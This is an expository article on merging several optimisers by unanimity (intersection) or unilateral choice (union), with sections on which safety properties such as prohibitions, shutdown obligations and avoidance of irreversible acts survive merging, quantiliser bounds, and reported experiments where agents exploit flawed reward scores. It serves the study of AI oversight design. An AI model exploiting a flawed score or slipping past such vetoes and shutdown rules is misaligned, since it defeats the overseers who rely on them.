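# Merging several optimisers into one by unanimity or by unilateral choice

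## The two ways of merging optimisers

Decision theorists often model an agent as a rule that takes a problem and returns the options the agent would be willing to choose. There are two simple ways to merge several such agents when they face the same problem. The merged agent may choose only the options that every member would choose, which is the intersection of their acceptable options, or it may choose any option that at least one member would choose, which is the union. A committee in which each member holds a veto works roughly in the first way, and a partnership in which any partner can sign for the firm works roughly in the second.

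Cleo Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, called the first merged agent a unanimous coalition and the second a unilateral coalition. Nardo wrote the post for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, while taking part in SERI MATS, a training programme in AI safety research. LessWrong's *Game Theory* index page lists the post under 11 November 2023. Nardo defines the coalitions in a few lines of a table of operations on agents and proves nothing about them. The definitions are exact, though, and the coalitions' basic properties follow from them by short arguments.

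### Optimisers and their choice sets

Let X be the set of options an agent can choose from. A task is a function u: X → R that assigns to each option x its payoff u(x), which is whatever results from choosing x. R is the set of possible payoffs, which need not be numbers. An optimiser is a function ψ: (X → R) → P(X) that takes a task and returns a set of options, where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. The set ψ(u) is the optimiser's choice set in the task u, and the options in it are the ones the optimiser accepts.

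The choice set ψ(u) contains the options the agent might choose, without giving their probabilities or specifying which one the agent will take. Nardo calls such a model possibilistic. A probabilistic model would be a function from tasks to distributions over X, and a model of actual choices would be a function from tasks to single options. The possibilistic model is weaker than either, but observing the agent choose an option outside ψ(u) would still refute it. Anyone who builds such an agent must also supply a tie-break, which determines much of the agent's behaviour when the choice set is large.

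A choice set may be empty or contain one option, several, or all of X. For example, a maximiser's choice set is all of X in a task where every option has the same payoff. An optimiser is total if its choice set is never empty. Nardo interprets an empty choice set as a model that has broken down, or as a decision program that throws an exception or never halts.

Four optimisers come up again and again:

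- The maximiser accepts the options with the highest payoff: argmax(u) = {x ∈ X : u(x) ≥ u(x′) for every x′ ∈ X}. This is the agent of classical game theory.
- The satisficer has an anchor, a fixed option s, and accepts everything at least as good as the anchor: {x ∈ X : u(x) ≥ u(s)}. The anchor might be the default, or doing nothing, or an option that a human has approved. It always passes its own test, so a satisficer is total. The idea comes from Herbert Simon, who held that satisficing describes people and institutions accurately.
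- The quantiliser accepts the options in the top fraction ε of X, where a fixed distribution π over X measures the fractions. If π is uniform and ε is one half, it accepts the better half of the options. Jessica Taylor's original quantiliser is probabilistic and returns a distribution over options; Nardo's version keeps only the information about which options can come up.
- The fixed-choice agent accepts the same set S ⊆ X in every task, whatever the payoffs. A program that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma is one example. So, in a degenerate sense, is a printed list of permitted actions.

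### The two coalitions and where they come from

Let Z be a collection of optimisers that share the same X and the same R. These are the members. The two merged optimisers are

unanimous coalition of Z: u ↦ ⋂ {ψ(u) : ψ ∈ Z}

unilateral coalition of Z: u ↦ ⋃ {ψ(u) : ψ ∈ Z}

Each member forms a choice set for the task, and the merger keeps the options found in all of the sets (unanimity) or in at least one of them (unilateral choice). It doesn't need reasons, scores or rankings from the members.

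Before Nardo's post, Martin Escardó and Paulo Oliva (2010) studied almost the same kind of function as Nardo's optimiser, under the name of selection functions. Their paper, *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion and Backward Induction*, connects games with proof theory, the branch of logic concerned with the structure of proofs. Jules Hedges (2013), in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, extended their theory from games where players move in turn to games where they move at the same time. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2014) rewrote it for economists in *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games*, and Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*, gave the field the name that Nardo uses. The selection function in the 2015 paper has the type (X → R) → P(X), so it is the same as Nardo's optimiser.

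The earlier computer-science work concentrated on selection functions that return a single option. Hedges and colleagues let them return a set, because a function can reach its maximum at several points. This change matters a great deal for merging, since neither coalition would generally exist with single-valued functions. If one member returns a and another returns b, there is no option that both accept and there are two that at least one accepts, so neither merger returns a single option. The 2014 economics paper deals mainly with total selection functions, on the ground that an agent must always have some preferred move. The 2015 definition doesn't require totality, and neither does Nardo's. A merger by intersection can't require it, because the members may have no option in common.

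### One task for members with different goals

Both formulas give every member the same u, which at first seems to rule out the interesting case where members want different things. If payoffs are utilities, an agent that wants speed and an agent that wants safety face different tasks, so there is no common u to put into either formula.

Nardo avoids this by moving the preferences out of the task and into the optimiser. Suppose a robot chooses from X, and u: X → W gives the state of the world that would follow from each option. You know that the robot maximises either the number of paperclips or the number of happy humans, but you don't know which. The functions p and h give these two numbers, respectively, for each state of the world. On what Nardo calls the subjective account, the payoffs are numbers and you know that the robot applies argmax, but you don't know whether its task is p∘u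 or h∘u (the composite p∘u takes an option to the number of paperclips it leads to). On the objective account, the payoffs are states of the world and you know that the task is u, but you don't know whether the robot's optimiser sends u to argmax(p∘u) or to argmax(h∘u).

The two accounts predict the same choices for a single robot, but they are not interchangeable for a merger. Only the objective account gives a paperclip robot and a happy-human robot a shared task that both coalitions can take as input.

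States of the world are awkward to write down, but a vector of numbers can often represent them. Hedges and colleagues treat ordinary games this way. In their version of the textbook game about a couple choosing between ballet and football, each pair of choices leads to a pair of numbers. The wife's selection function maximises the first number and the husband's maximises the second. Adding a cinema to the game, as they do, changes the options and outcomes but not the spouses' aims. The same representation works for a coalition, even though its members all judge the same options, whereas each spouse controls only their own movements. A single task can have outcomes with several coordinates, which each member is free to weigh in its own way.

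### A worked example

Take six options whose payoffs are pairs, (speed, safety), with larger numbers better. The last option, s, is the default. Three members judge them.

Member A is a maximiser with slack, a variant also in Nardo's list. It accepts any option whose speed is within 3 of the best available, and behaves like a maximiser with a coarse measuring instrument. Member B is a satisficer that looks only at safety. Its anchor is s, so it accepts any option with a safety of 5 or more. Member C is a quantiliser that adds speed and safety and accepts the top half of the six options.

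| Option | Speed | Safety | Sum | A | B | C | Unanimous | Unilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1 | 11 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| b | 9 | 6 | 15 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| c | 7 | 7 | 14 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| d | 4 | 9 | 13 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| e | 2 | 3 | 5 | no | no | no | no | no |
| s (default) | 0 | 5 | 5 | no | yes | no | no | yes |

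The best speed is 10, so A's cut-off is 7 and its choice set is {a, b, c}. B's choice set is {b, c, d, s}, and C's is {b, c, d}. The unanimous coalition therefore accepts {b, c}, and the unilateral coalition accepts {a, b, c, d, s}.

The intersection excludes both the fastest option, a, and the safest, d, leaving two options that do fairly well on both speed and safety. The rule does not specifically select compromises; these two survive because the members are lenient enough for their accepted options to overlap. The union includes a, which has a safety of 1, because A alone accepts it, and the default because B alone does. It excludes option e, which fails all three members' tests. Removing member C would change neither the intersection nor the union in this task.

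A unanimous coalition accepts only the options that every member has already accepted, which is easy to confuse with optimising under a constraint. Suppose a rulebook, treated as a fixed-choice agent, permits only {c, d, s}. Its unanimous coalition with A accepts {a, b, c} ∩ {c, d, s} = {c}. Nardo calls this operation filtering, and also uses it to model supervision, where one optimiser passes or blocks what another has accepted. Now suppose instead that A considers only permitted options from the start, and looks for speeds within 3 of the best permitted speed. That speed is 7, so the cut-off falls to 4 and A accepts {c, d}. The results differ because, under filtering, A's cut-off still depends on options that the rulebook forbids. To perform the second operation, Nardo gives every forbidden option a payoff so bad that the optimiser avoids it whenever it can, and then runs the optimiser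 on the altered task.

### Selectivity

An optimiser ψ₁ is more selective than another optimiser ψ₂ if its choice set is contained in ψ₂'s in every task: ψ₁(u) ⊆ ψ₂(u) for all u. The relation is weak, so every optimiser counts as more selective than itself. Many pairs of optimisers are not comparable.

C is not more selective than B, because its choice set does not lie inside B's in every task. It does in the six-option task, where C's choice set is {b, c, d} and B's is {b, c, d, s}. But if b's payoff changes to (15, 0), C still accepts b for its high sum, while B rejects it for its lack of safety. A designer who had tested the two only on the first task could easily have concluded that C was more selective.

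In this order, the unanimous coalition is the least selective of all the optimisers that are at least as selective as every member. It is one of these optimisers because an intersection lies inside each of the sets intersected. Now let φ be any other such optimiser. If φ accepts x in the task u, then every member accepts x in u, so x lies in the intersection. Hence φ(u) ⊆ ⋂ψ(u) for every u, so φ is at least as selective as the unanimous coalition.

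The unilateral coalition accepts the union of the options its members accept, so it is less selective than each member. Any other optimiser that is less selective than every member must accept at least this union. The unilateral coalition is therefore the most selective optimiser that accepts everything any member might choose. Mathematicians call the intersection the greatest lower bound of the members and the union their least upper bound.

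The order in which members join makes no difference, and neither does duplication, so ten copies of B have the same influence as one. A new member can never enlarge the intersection or shrink the union.

Nardo defines a satisficer with several anchors, which accepts an option only if it is at least as good as all of them. This agent is the unanimous coalition of single-anchor satisficers, one for each anchor. Adding anchors makes the agent more selective, and if every option in X is an anchor, the agent is the maximiser. In the example, suppose six agents judge options only by safety, each anchored at a different option. Five of them accept at least two options. The unanimous coalition of all six accepts only d, the safest option, as a safety-maximiser would. The unilateral coalition accepts all of X, since each option passes the test of the agent anchored at it.

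This bears on what AI safety researchers call mild optimisation, which replaces the maximiser with something less selective. They hope to reduce the effect of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises hard for it. Merging mild agents by unanimity produces an agent closer to the maximiser, and merging enough of them can produce the maximiser itself.

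### Whether utility functions would do

A commenter on Nardo's post doubted that any of this generality is needed. The commenter took the post to be offering agents that utility-maximisers cannot imitate, but wrote that ["most of these behaviors exist for maximizers of certain utility functions"]. The commenter had not yet seen a problem in AI safety that requires the wider theory, particularly if one allows for agents with limited information.

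In one sense the objection is right. For a single task and any non-empty choice set, a maximiser will accept exactly the same options if the accepted options have utility 1 and the rest have utility 0. Hedges and colleagues concede that one can redefine the preferences of the diner in their own example, who always orders the second most expensive wine, so that this wine ranks highest. They reply that the redescription matches the choice but gets its cause wrong, because the diner may simply be following a habit.

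The commenter is also right that finitely many levels of utility are enough to rank finitely many outcomes. This removes the storage advantage Nardo had claimed, which was that a task with n options and m possible outcomes takes only about n log m bits to store, while a task with real-valued payoffs takes infinitely many.

A different question is whether a single utility function works in every task. Nardo's definition requires this: a function v from payoffs to real numbers is a utility function of ψ if ψ(u) = argmax(v∘u) for all u. Member A has no such function. In the six-option task, A accepts the payoff (7, 7) and rejects (4, 9), so v would have to rank (7, 7) higher. But when these are the only two payoffs on offer, A accepts both, since 4 is within 3 of 7, so v would have to rank them equally. A utility function that varied with the task would only restate the optimiser in a longer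 form.

Merging strengthens the case, because merging utility-maximisers can produce an optimiser that isn't one. If one member maximises speed and another maximises safety, their unilateral coalition accepts {a, d} and rejects b in the six-option task, so a utility function for the coalition would have to rank (10, 1) above (9, 6). But in a task whose only payoffs are (10, 1) and (9, 6), each member accepts a different one and the coalition accepts both, so the function would have to rank them equally. The unanimous coalition of the same two members isn't a utility-maximiser either, because it accepts nothing in the six-option task, and a maximiser with finitely many options always accepts something.

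Nardo's own reasons are mostly about single agents. The most useful one for judging a merger is that, if the task describes the physical results of each option, an experimenter can put an agent into different environments, watch what it chooses, and so learn its optimiser without knowing its preferences beforehand. If the task already contains the agent's preferences, the experimenter cannot vary the task at will. Nardo also expects neural networks to pass through stages in training at which no utility function describes them, so a theory of how agency emerges would have to cover those stages too. The post offers no measurements to support this conjecture.

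In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, published the same day, a reader asked whether the central observation was rather trivial. Nardo agreed that the mathematics was, but defended the definition because it makes the Nash equilibria between two optimisers form another optimiser. This fails if one describes agents by utility functions or preference orders. The two coalitions are also optimisers, since each is a function from tasks to sets of options, so each can join a further merger as a member.

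## Which safety properties the merged agent inherits

If one member of a coalition never does anything irreversible, a unanimous coalition won't either. A unilateral coalition avoids irreversible actions only if every member does. For other kinds of good behaviour, one member is enough under unilateral choice but not under unanimity, and some kinds can disappear under both rules.

A behaviour can be expressed as a condition on the choice set ψ(u) that should hold in specified tasks. The unanimous coalition's choice set is the intersection of its members' sets, which is any member's set with zero or more options removed. If removing options can't break the condition, the unanimous coalition therefore satisfies it whenever at least one member does. The unilateral coalition's choice set is the union, which is any member's set with zero or more options added, so the same result holds for conditions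 that adding options can't break. Both rules work on one task at a time, so a condition that a member meets only in certain tasks carries over in those tasks.

### Prohibition, availability and obligation

Many safety requirements take one of three forms. Let K be the set of safe options, G a set of options of some useful kind, and d a single option, such as shutting down.

- A prohibition says that the agent never chooses an option outside K: ψ(u) ⊆ K.
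- An availability says that the choice set always contains at least one option from G: ψ(u) ∩ G ≠ ∅.
- An obligation says that the agent accepts d and nothing else: ψ(u) = {d}.

| Property | When the unanimous coalition has it | When the unilateral coalition has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | If any member has it | Only if every member has it |
| Availability of some option in G | Not guaranteed, even if every member has it | If any member has it |
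| Availability of one particular option | Only if every member has it | If any member has it |
| Obligation | If every member has it; with one such member, the choice set is {d} or empty | If every member has it |

If one member's choice set lies inside the permitted set K, so does the intersection, because it is a subset of that member's set. The union lies inside K exactly when every member's choice set does, because a single member who accepts an unsafe option puts it into the union. Members may also have different prohibitions. If one never leaves K₁ and another never leaves K₂, the intersection stays inside K₁ ∩ K₂, but the union is only guaranteed to stay inside K₁ ∪ K₂. For example, if one member never deletes files but may publish them, and another never publishes files but may delete them, their unilateral coalition may do either.

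Availability holds for the union if at least one member accepts an option in G. It can fail for the intersection even if every member accepts an option in G, because they may accept different ones. If G has only one option, members who each accept something from G all accept that option, so the intersection contains it.

An obligation to choose d means that d is available and everything else is prohibited. If one member has this obligation, the intersection inherits the prohibition, but it is empty if any other member would not choose d. The union contains d and every alternative that another member would choose, so it may not inherit the prohibition.

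Some conditions that survive the removal of options do not behave like prohibitions. One is predictability, which requires an agent to accept at most one option. The unanimous coalition is predictable if any one of its members is. The unilateral coalition can be unpredictable even if all of its members are predictable, because it accepts at least two options whenever two members accept different ones.

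### Shutting down, asking a human and avoiding irreversible acts

For example, a robot looking after an archive with a full disk could delete old records, compress them, message the operator, phone the supervisor or shut down. Member P accepts {compress, message}, and member Q accepts {delete, compress, phone}. The unanimous coalition accepts only {compress}, and the unilateral coalition accepts {delete, compress, message, phone}.

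Deleting is the irreversible act here. The unanimous coalition never accepts it because P never does, but the unilateral coalition accepts it because Q does. Both members are willing to ask a human, but the unanimous coalition isn't, because they would ask different people. The designer can fix this by making "ask a human" a single option and leaving the choice of person to a later step. Both members then accept the same option, so the unanimous coalition does too. What a unanimous coalition inherits therefore depends partly on how finely the designer divides up the options.

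Now someone presses the robot's off switch. An optimiser's only input is the task, so the payoffs must record the press. P now accepts only shutting down. If Q accepts {shut down, compress}, the unanimous coalition shuts down. If Q accepts only {compress}, the intersection is empty, and what happens depends on the designer's fallback. Either way, P keeps every act other than shutting down out of the intersection, but shutting down is in it only if Q accepts it too.

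Under unilateral choice, P's obligation becomes only a possibility. The union contains both shutting down and compressing, so a tie-break could always pick compressing. Availability is also hard to test by watching the robot, because no number of observed choices can refute the claim that it might have shut down. By contrast, the claim that the robot never deletes records can be refuted by a single deletion.

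The designer could instead give shutting down priority whenever it is in the union. The merged agent would then shut down when P is obliged to, but also whenever any other member merely finds shutting down acceptable. In the earlier example with speed and safety, only member B accepted the default, and B also accepted three other options. A unilateral coalition that gave the default priority would still choose it, even though all three members accepted b and c.

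### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a well-known division that looks similar. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its final state repeats forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, any execution that violates the property has a finite opening stretch whose every continuation also violates it. One example is mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes are never in their critical sections (the parts of a program that only one process may run at a time) together. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.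 Examples are termination and the guarantee that every request eventually gets a response.

When the options are whole executions, liveness properties are prohibitions, just as safety properties are, and not requirements that some option be available. A program has either kind of property only if all of its executions belong to the set that defines the property. For example, the liveness property "every request eventually gets a response" prohibits any execution in which some request never gets one. The unanimous coalition therefore has a safety or liveness property if any one member has it, while the unilateral coalition has it only if every member does.

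Availability differs in requiring only that some executions are good. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) discuss the requirement that every initial state has at least one execution that terminates, which is not equivalent to any liveness property. They call a requirement on the whole set of executions a hyperproperty, and show that removing executions can break one.

Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing specifying which. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on the secret. If you keep only the executions that output the secret, the system always leaks it. A unanimous merger can do this if another member accepts only the output that equals the secret. If every member's set of acceptable outputs is independent of the secret, so are the intersection and union of those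 sets. But having only one such member doesn't guarantee secrecy under either rule.

Liveness also creates a difficulty for unanimity. In one of their proofs, Alpern and Schneider use two liveness properties, that an execution eventually repeats the state a forever and that it eventually repeats the state b forever. No execution has both. If one member accepts only executions with the first property and another accepts only executions with the second, their unanimous coalition accepts nothing. Every finite opening stretch is still compatible with either member's aim, so monitoring an execution step by step would never reveal the conflict. The designer has to look for it in the members' aims.

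### Consent to act and the power to block

Each member's choice set either includes a given option or excludes it. The intersection contains only the options that every member includes, so any one member can exclude an option. This is one of De Morgan's laws, which states that the complement of an intersection is the union of the complements. Requiring unanimity to act therefore lets any member block unilaterally, while letting any member act unilaterally means that blocking requires unanimity.

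Saying that a system "requires unanimity" means little until the designer specifies which action needs everyone's consent. If that action is continuing to run, any member can stop the system, whereas if it is shutting down, any member can keep the system running. When X includes both options, the intersection gives neither priority and is empty if members disagree. A veto then leads to whichever option the designer has made the fallback.

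Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems*, study control systems with several supervisors, each of which may observe only part of what has happened and makes a local decision about whether an event may occur next. A fusion rule combines these decisions. In the general form of the problem, each controllable event has its own fusion rule, and the problem splits into a separate one for each event. Under this scheme, the archive robot could require unanimity before it deletes anything but let any one member switch it off.

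According to Ritsuka and Rudie, Yoo and Lafortune showed in 2002 that the conjunctive rule (every supervisor must say yes) and the disjunctive rule (one yes is enough) are incomparable, meaning that each solves problems the other cannot.

One of Ritsuka and Rudie's examples shows why. There are four possible histories, a, b, ab and bb, and the right answer is yes after b and no after the other three. The first supervisor sees only the a's and the second sees only the b's. Suppose the first says yes if it has seen no a, and the second says yes if it has seen exactly one b. Unanimity then always gives the right answer, because the first supervisor blocks a and ab, and the second blocks bb. Unilateral choice fails whatever rules the supervisors follow, because one of them would have to say yes after b. The first can't distinguish b from bb, and the second can't distinguish b from ab, so either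 one would also say yes after a history where the right answer is no. If the right answers are reversed, unilateral choice works and unanimity fails.

With partial information, unanimity can work if at least one member can recognise each situation that calls for a no. Unilateral choice can work if the same is true of situations that call for a yes. A designer who expects some situations of each sort may want both rules. Yoo and Lafortune proposed a general architecture that combines them, according to *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Bisimulation Equivalence* (2011).

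### Mildness

A more selective agent is more cautious about dangers that some member recognises and rejects, but it may not be more cautious about dangers that every member has missed. Unanimity can turn a group of satisficers into a maximiser, as in the earlier example with the anchors. It has a similar effect on quantilisers, and in that case we can calculate the size of the effect.

Taylor's original quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to a base distribution γ. In *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests weighting each action in γ by how likely a human is to perform it. Its example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether it causes a crash. If humans seldom do things that crash the market, γ gives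 those actions a low probability, which limits how often a quantiliser can choose them.

The limit follows from the way the quantiliser draws. It takes γ, sets the probability of everything outside the top fraction q to zero, and divides what remains by q so that the total is 1. The probability of any event E under the quantiliser is therefore at most γ(E)/q. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proves this for single actions, including any action split by the cut-off. The same bound applies to expected costs if costs are never negative. The expected cost of drawing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of drawing from γ, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. The method's main attraction is that this holds even if nobody knows what the costs are.

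If two merged top-10% quantilisers share the same γ and their scores are independent under γ, the probability that an action is in both top tenths is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that it is in at least one is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. The obvious way to draw from either merged set is again in proportion to γ. The bound is then 1/0.01 = 100 times the base for the unanimous coalition and 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times the base for the unilateral coalition. With three such members, the figures would be 1,000 and about 3.7.

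The merged agent's factor depends on how probable its choice set is under γ. If the two scores were identical, both coalitions would keep the original factor of 10. If the scores conflicted, the overlap could be tiny, and the unanimous coalition's factor would have no upper limit. The union is always at least as probable as any one member's choice set, so its bound is never worse than that of its mildest member. The condition "the choice set has a base probability of at least q" still holds when options are added to the set, but can fail when options are removed. Mildness in this sense behaves like an availability, and a unanimous coalition can lose it even if every member has it.

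The unilateral coalition behaves more mildly but gets lower scores. Every option in the intersection is in the top tenth on both scores, whereas an option drawn from the union has only about a 53% chance (0.1/0.19) of being in the top tenth on a given score.

Carey's version of the bound accounts for this trade-off. It splits the true value of an action into the score U and an unknown remainder I. Suppose that I is never positive, so the score never understates an action's true value, and that the average of I under γ is at least −k. Then the expected true value of a quantiliser's choice is at least its expected score minus k/q. The same argument works for any set with base probability m, with m in place of q. The possible loss is therefore up to 100k for the unanimous coalition in the example and about 5.3k for the unilateral one. These losses have to be weighed against the difference in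 expected score.

These are worst cases, and they depend on the assumption about I. Carey shows that if I can be arbitrarily large in either direction, a quantiliser with q below 1 has no guarantee, and imitating γ gives the best one. Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. One score rewarded a car for being far to the right when the aim was to finish quickly, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third task, a pinball game, the agent could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the quantilisers did better at the real aim than an agent trained to maximise the score. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the car and pinball tasks. The only substantial improvement over imitation was on the hopping task, and it came from the top-1% quantiliser, the most selective one tested. So a quantiliser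 with a weak guarantee can still get good results, and the factor of 100 isn't a forecast of harm.

The worst case gets worse when the agent acts repeatedly. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of γ. If the harm comes from a particular pair of actions, drawn independently in two rounds, the factors for each round multiply. A single top-10% quantiliser could then make the pair up to 100 times as likely as under γ, the unanimous coalition up to 10,000 times, and the unilateral coalition up to about 28 times.

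Unanimity does, however, give each member a veto. Suppose that disastrous actions have a total probability of 1 in 1,000 under γ. If both members mistakenly score these actions highly, the unanimous coalition may choose one up to 10% of the time, compared with 1% for either member alone and about 0.5% for the unilateral coalition. If one member rejects every disastrous action, the unanimous coalition never chooses one, but the unilateral coalition may still do so up to about 0.5% of the time.

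Between these extremes, the unanimous coalition's worst-case factor is 100(1 − r), where r is the share of the disastrous probability that at least one member rejects. This is lower than a single quantiliser's 10 only if r is above 90%, and lower than the unilateral coalition's 5.3 only if r is above about 95%. Independent scores do not ensure protection, because two scores can be independent over γ as a whole and still both be high for the same rare disaster.

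Combining a single quantiliser with a lenient rulebook is one way to get a veto while raising the factor less than merging two demanding optimisers would. Suppose the rulebook forbids options with a total base probability of 10%. If the quantiliser draws from the top tenth of the permitted options, its choice set has a base probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the factor rises only from 10 to about 11. Filtering the quantiliser's choices afterwards has a less predictable effect. If half of the top tenth is forbidden, the factor is 20, and if all of it is forbidden, no options remain.

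Alternatively, one quantiliser can draw an action and the other can approve or reject it, with no redraw after a rejection. Any approved action is then at most 10 times as likely as under γ, because the first quantiliser's bound still applies and the second can only reject actions. The further factor of 10 in the unanimous coalition comes from redrawing until both agree. If the scores are independent, the second quantiliser rejects 90% of proposals, so without redrawing, the arrangement is only as safe and useful as what the agent does when no action is approved.

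## What to do when the members agree on nothing

Suppose there are 100 options, and each of three members accepts any given option with 20% probability, independently of the others. The probability that all three accept a given option is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the expected overlap is 0.8 options, and the chance that they share no option is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. With two members the chance would be under 2%, with four about 85%, and with five about 97%. For the chance of no overlap to fall to 5%, three members would each have to accept about 31% of the options, and ten members about 70%.

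Real members are rarely independent. Members with similar training or evidence tend to accept more of the same options than independent members would, and members with opposed aims tend to accept fewer. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, 2026) studied five datasets of real and simulated human judgements. In one, annotators ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could flag any they found unacceptable. At least one answer was acceptable to everyone in 175 of the 319 cases. In all 60 cases built from a survey about the choices of self-driving cars, at least one of 100 policies was acceptable to all 137 simulated voters. In the other three datasets, which covered elections, kidney allocation and synthetic voters, no case had an option that everyone accepted.

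### What an empty choice set means

For a single agent, an empty choice set is a sign that the model or the agent's program has failed. A unanimous coalition can have an empty choice set even when every member works properly, because the members may disagree. But one broken member also empties the intersection, and one that never halts prevents the merger from finishing. A designer therefore needs a time limit and a log that distinguishes disagreement from failure.

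If the rule yields no option, a running machine will still do something, such as continue with its last command. If the designer doesn't specify this fallback, it will depend on incidental details of the implementation. Tests that check the rule's output for forbidden options may miss the omission, because an empty set contains none. The fallback must also satisfy the prohibitions, and the members' vetoes don't ensure that it will.

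### Defaults and questions

The simplest response is to abstain or take a fixed default. Consensus sampling, a method for merging generative models, does the same when the models agree too little. The main drawback is that the merged agent becomes less useful. In the opening example, it would only take the default in 45% of tasks. The default also carries risks. If the archive robot does nothing while its disk is full, it may lose new records. And a member that prefers the default can always get it by rejecting everything else.

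Asking a human brings in knowledge that the members may lack, but at 1,000 tasks a day the same example would produce about 450 questions. Someone answering that many may stop reading them carefully. The designer should have the system ask when the intersection is empty, and not include asking as an option in X, because any member could reject it there. The human may also be slow to answer, so the system still needs a default.

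Alternatively, the designer can require every member to accept the default s in every task. The intersection then always contains s. Satisficers anchored at s already meet this requirement, but a maximiser usually has to be altered. Adding s to every choice set has the same effect as adding it to the intersection:

⋂(ψ(u) ∪ {s}) = (⋂ψ(u)) ∪ {s}

If every member must accept option s, and the tie-break picks s only when the members agree on nothing else, the merged agent behaves exactly as it would with s as a fallback. The two approaches differ when the coalition joins a larger one. If all the members of the larger coalition accept s, they too always have an option they agree on. The drawback of requiring everyone to accept s is that no member can veto it, even in a task where it is dangerous.

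### Slack and constraints

Another remedy is to make the members more lenient. In the earlier six-option example, a pure speed-maximiser accepts only a, whose payoff is (10, 1), and a pure safety-maximiser accepts only d, whose payoff is (4, 9). If both members instead accept any option within some slack of their best score, they first agree when the slack reaches 3, and the options they agree on are b and c.

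Equal slack assumes that a unit of speed is comparable to a unit of safety. If a change of unit doubled every speed, a slack of 3 would leave b as the only agreed option. Slack can also weaken a limit that the designer meant to be firm. Member B accepts options with a safety of at least 5, but with a slack of 3 it also accepts e, which has a safety of 3. It is safer to give slack only to members that express preferences, and none to those that express prohibitions. The speed-maximiser needs a slack of only 1 to accept b, which B already accepts.

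Constraining can avoid the problem without any slack. Filtering the pure speed-maximiser's choice through B leaves nothing, because the maximiser accepts only a and B rejects it. If the maximiser is instead constrained to the options B accepts, {b, c, d, s}, it chooses b, which has the highest speed among them. With finitely many options, the constrained maximiser always finds a best one as long as B accepts something.

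However, the members no longer have equal roles. One sets the limits and the other chooses within them, and exchanging these roles can change the result. For example, a safety-maximiser confined to the options A accepts, {a, b, c}, would choose c. Constraining also makes B's mistakes matter more. If B wrongly accepts a dangerous option that is very fast, the constrained maximiser will choose it. Under filtering, the mistake matters only if the dangerous option is also the fastest of all.

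The designer has to treat the case where B accepts nothing separately, because the construction described earlier then gives every option the same worst payoff, so a maximiser accepts all of them.

### Lowering the quota

Under a quota rule, the merged agent accepts an option if at least a fixed number of members do. A quota of one gives the union of the members' accepted options, and a quota of all the members gives the intersection. In the opening example, lowering the quota from all three members to two raises the expected number of accepted options from 0.8 to 10.4, because the probability that at least two members accept a given option is 0.104. The chance of accepting none falls below 1 in 50,000.

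These figures depend on independence. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, asked which quotas work no matter how the members choose. In their model, each member supplies a choice set for every menu, and both the members and the merged agent must accept something from every finite menu.

Majority rule can select nothing. If three members face three options and each accepts a different one, no option gets two votes. Kretz and Puppe's Proposition 1 covers groups choosing from three or more options, with an exact half counting as a majority. According to the proposition, majority rule always selects something only when there are three options and either two or four members. This omits groups of two members with more than three options. With two members, one vote is already half, so majority rule is the same as the union and is never empty,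 however many options there are. Their Theorem 4 is correct for this case.

Theorem 4 follows from a pigeonhole argument. Suppose n members face m options and each member accepts at least one. There are then at least n acceptances across m options, so some option receives at least n/m of them, rounded up to a whole number. A higher quota can fail, because the members might each accept exactly one option and spread their acceptances as evenly as possible. The largest quota that never fails is therefore n/m, rounded up.

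| Members | Options | Majority | Largest quota that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 50 | 34 |

With 12 members and three options, a quota of 4 always selects at least one option, but a quota of 5 selects none if the members split evenly. If there are no more members than options, only the union (a quota of 1) is sure to select something. For a large group facing 100 options, the quota can be no more than about 1% of the members if it is to guarantee a result.

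Other ways of counting individual acceptances don't avoid this limit. Kretz and Puppe show that a rule must be a quota rule if it judges each option only by which members accept it, treats all members alike and all options on a menu alike, never drops an option because that option gains support, and adopts the members' choice function whenever they all share the same one.

Members that accept more options allow a higher quota. If each accepts at least k of the m options, the same counting argument gives a safe quota of nk/m, rounded up. For three members and 100 options, full unanimity is safe only if each member accepts at least 67 options, because the members then reject at most 33 each and their 99 rejections can't eliminate all 100 options. If members accept only 20 options each, the safe quota is one. A quota of two nearly always works when the members are independent, but it can fail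 every time if they are opposed.

A lower quota also weakens the members' vetoes. With n members and a quota of q, a prohibition is sure to carry over only if at least n − q + 1 members have it. With 12 members and a quota of 4, that means nine members, whereas one is enough under unanimity. Quotas are also sensitive to duplicates, since ten copies of one member can meet a quota of ten on their own. If the members are learned models with similar training, the count may therefore overstate how much independent support an option has.

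### Choosing what most members accept

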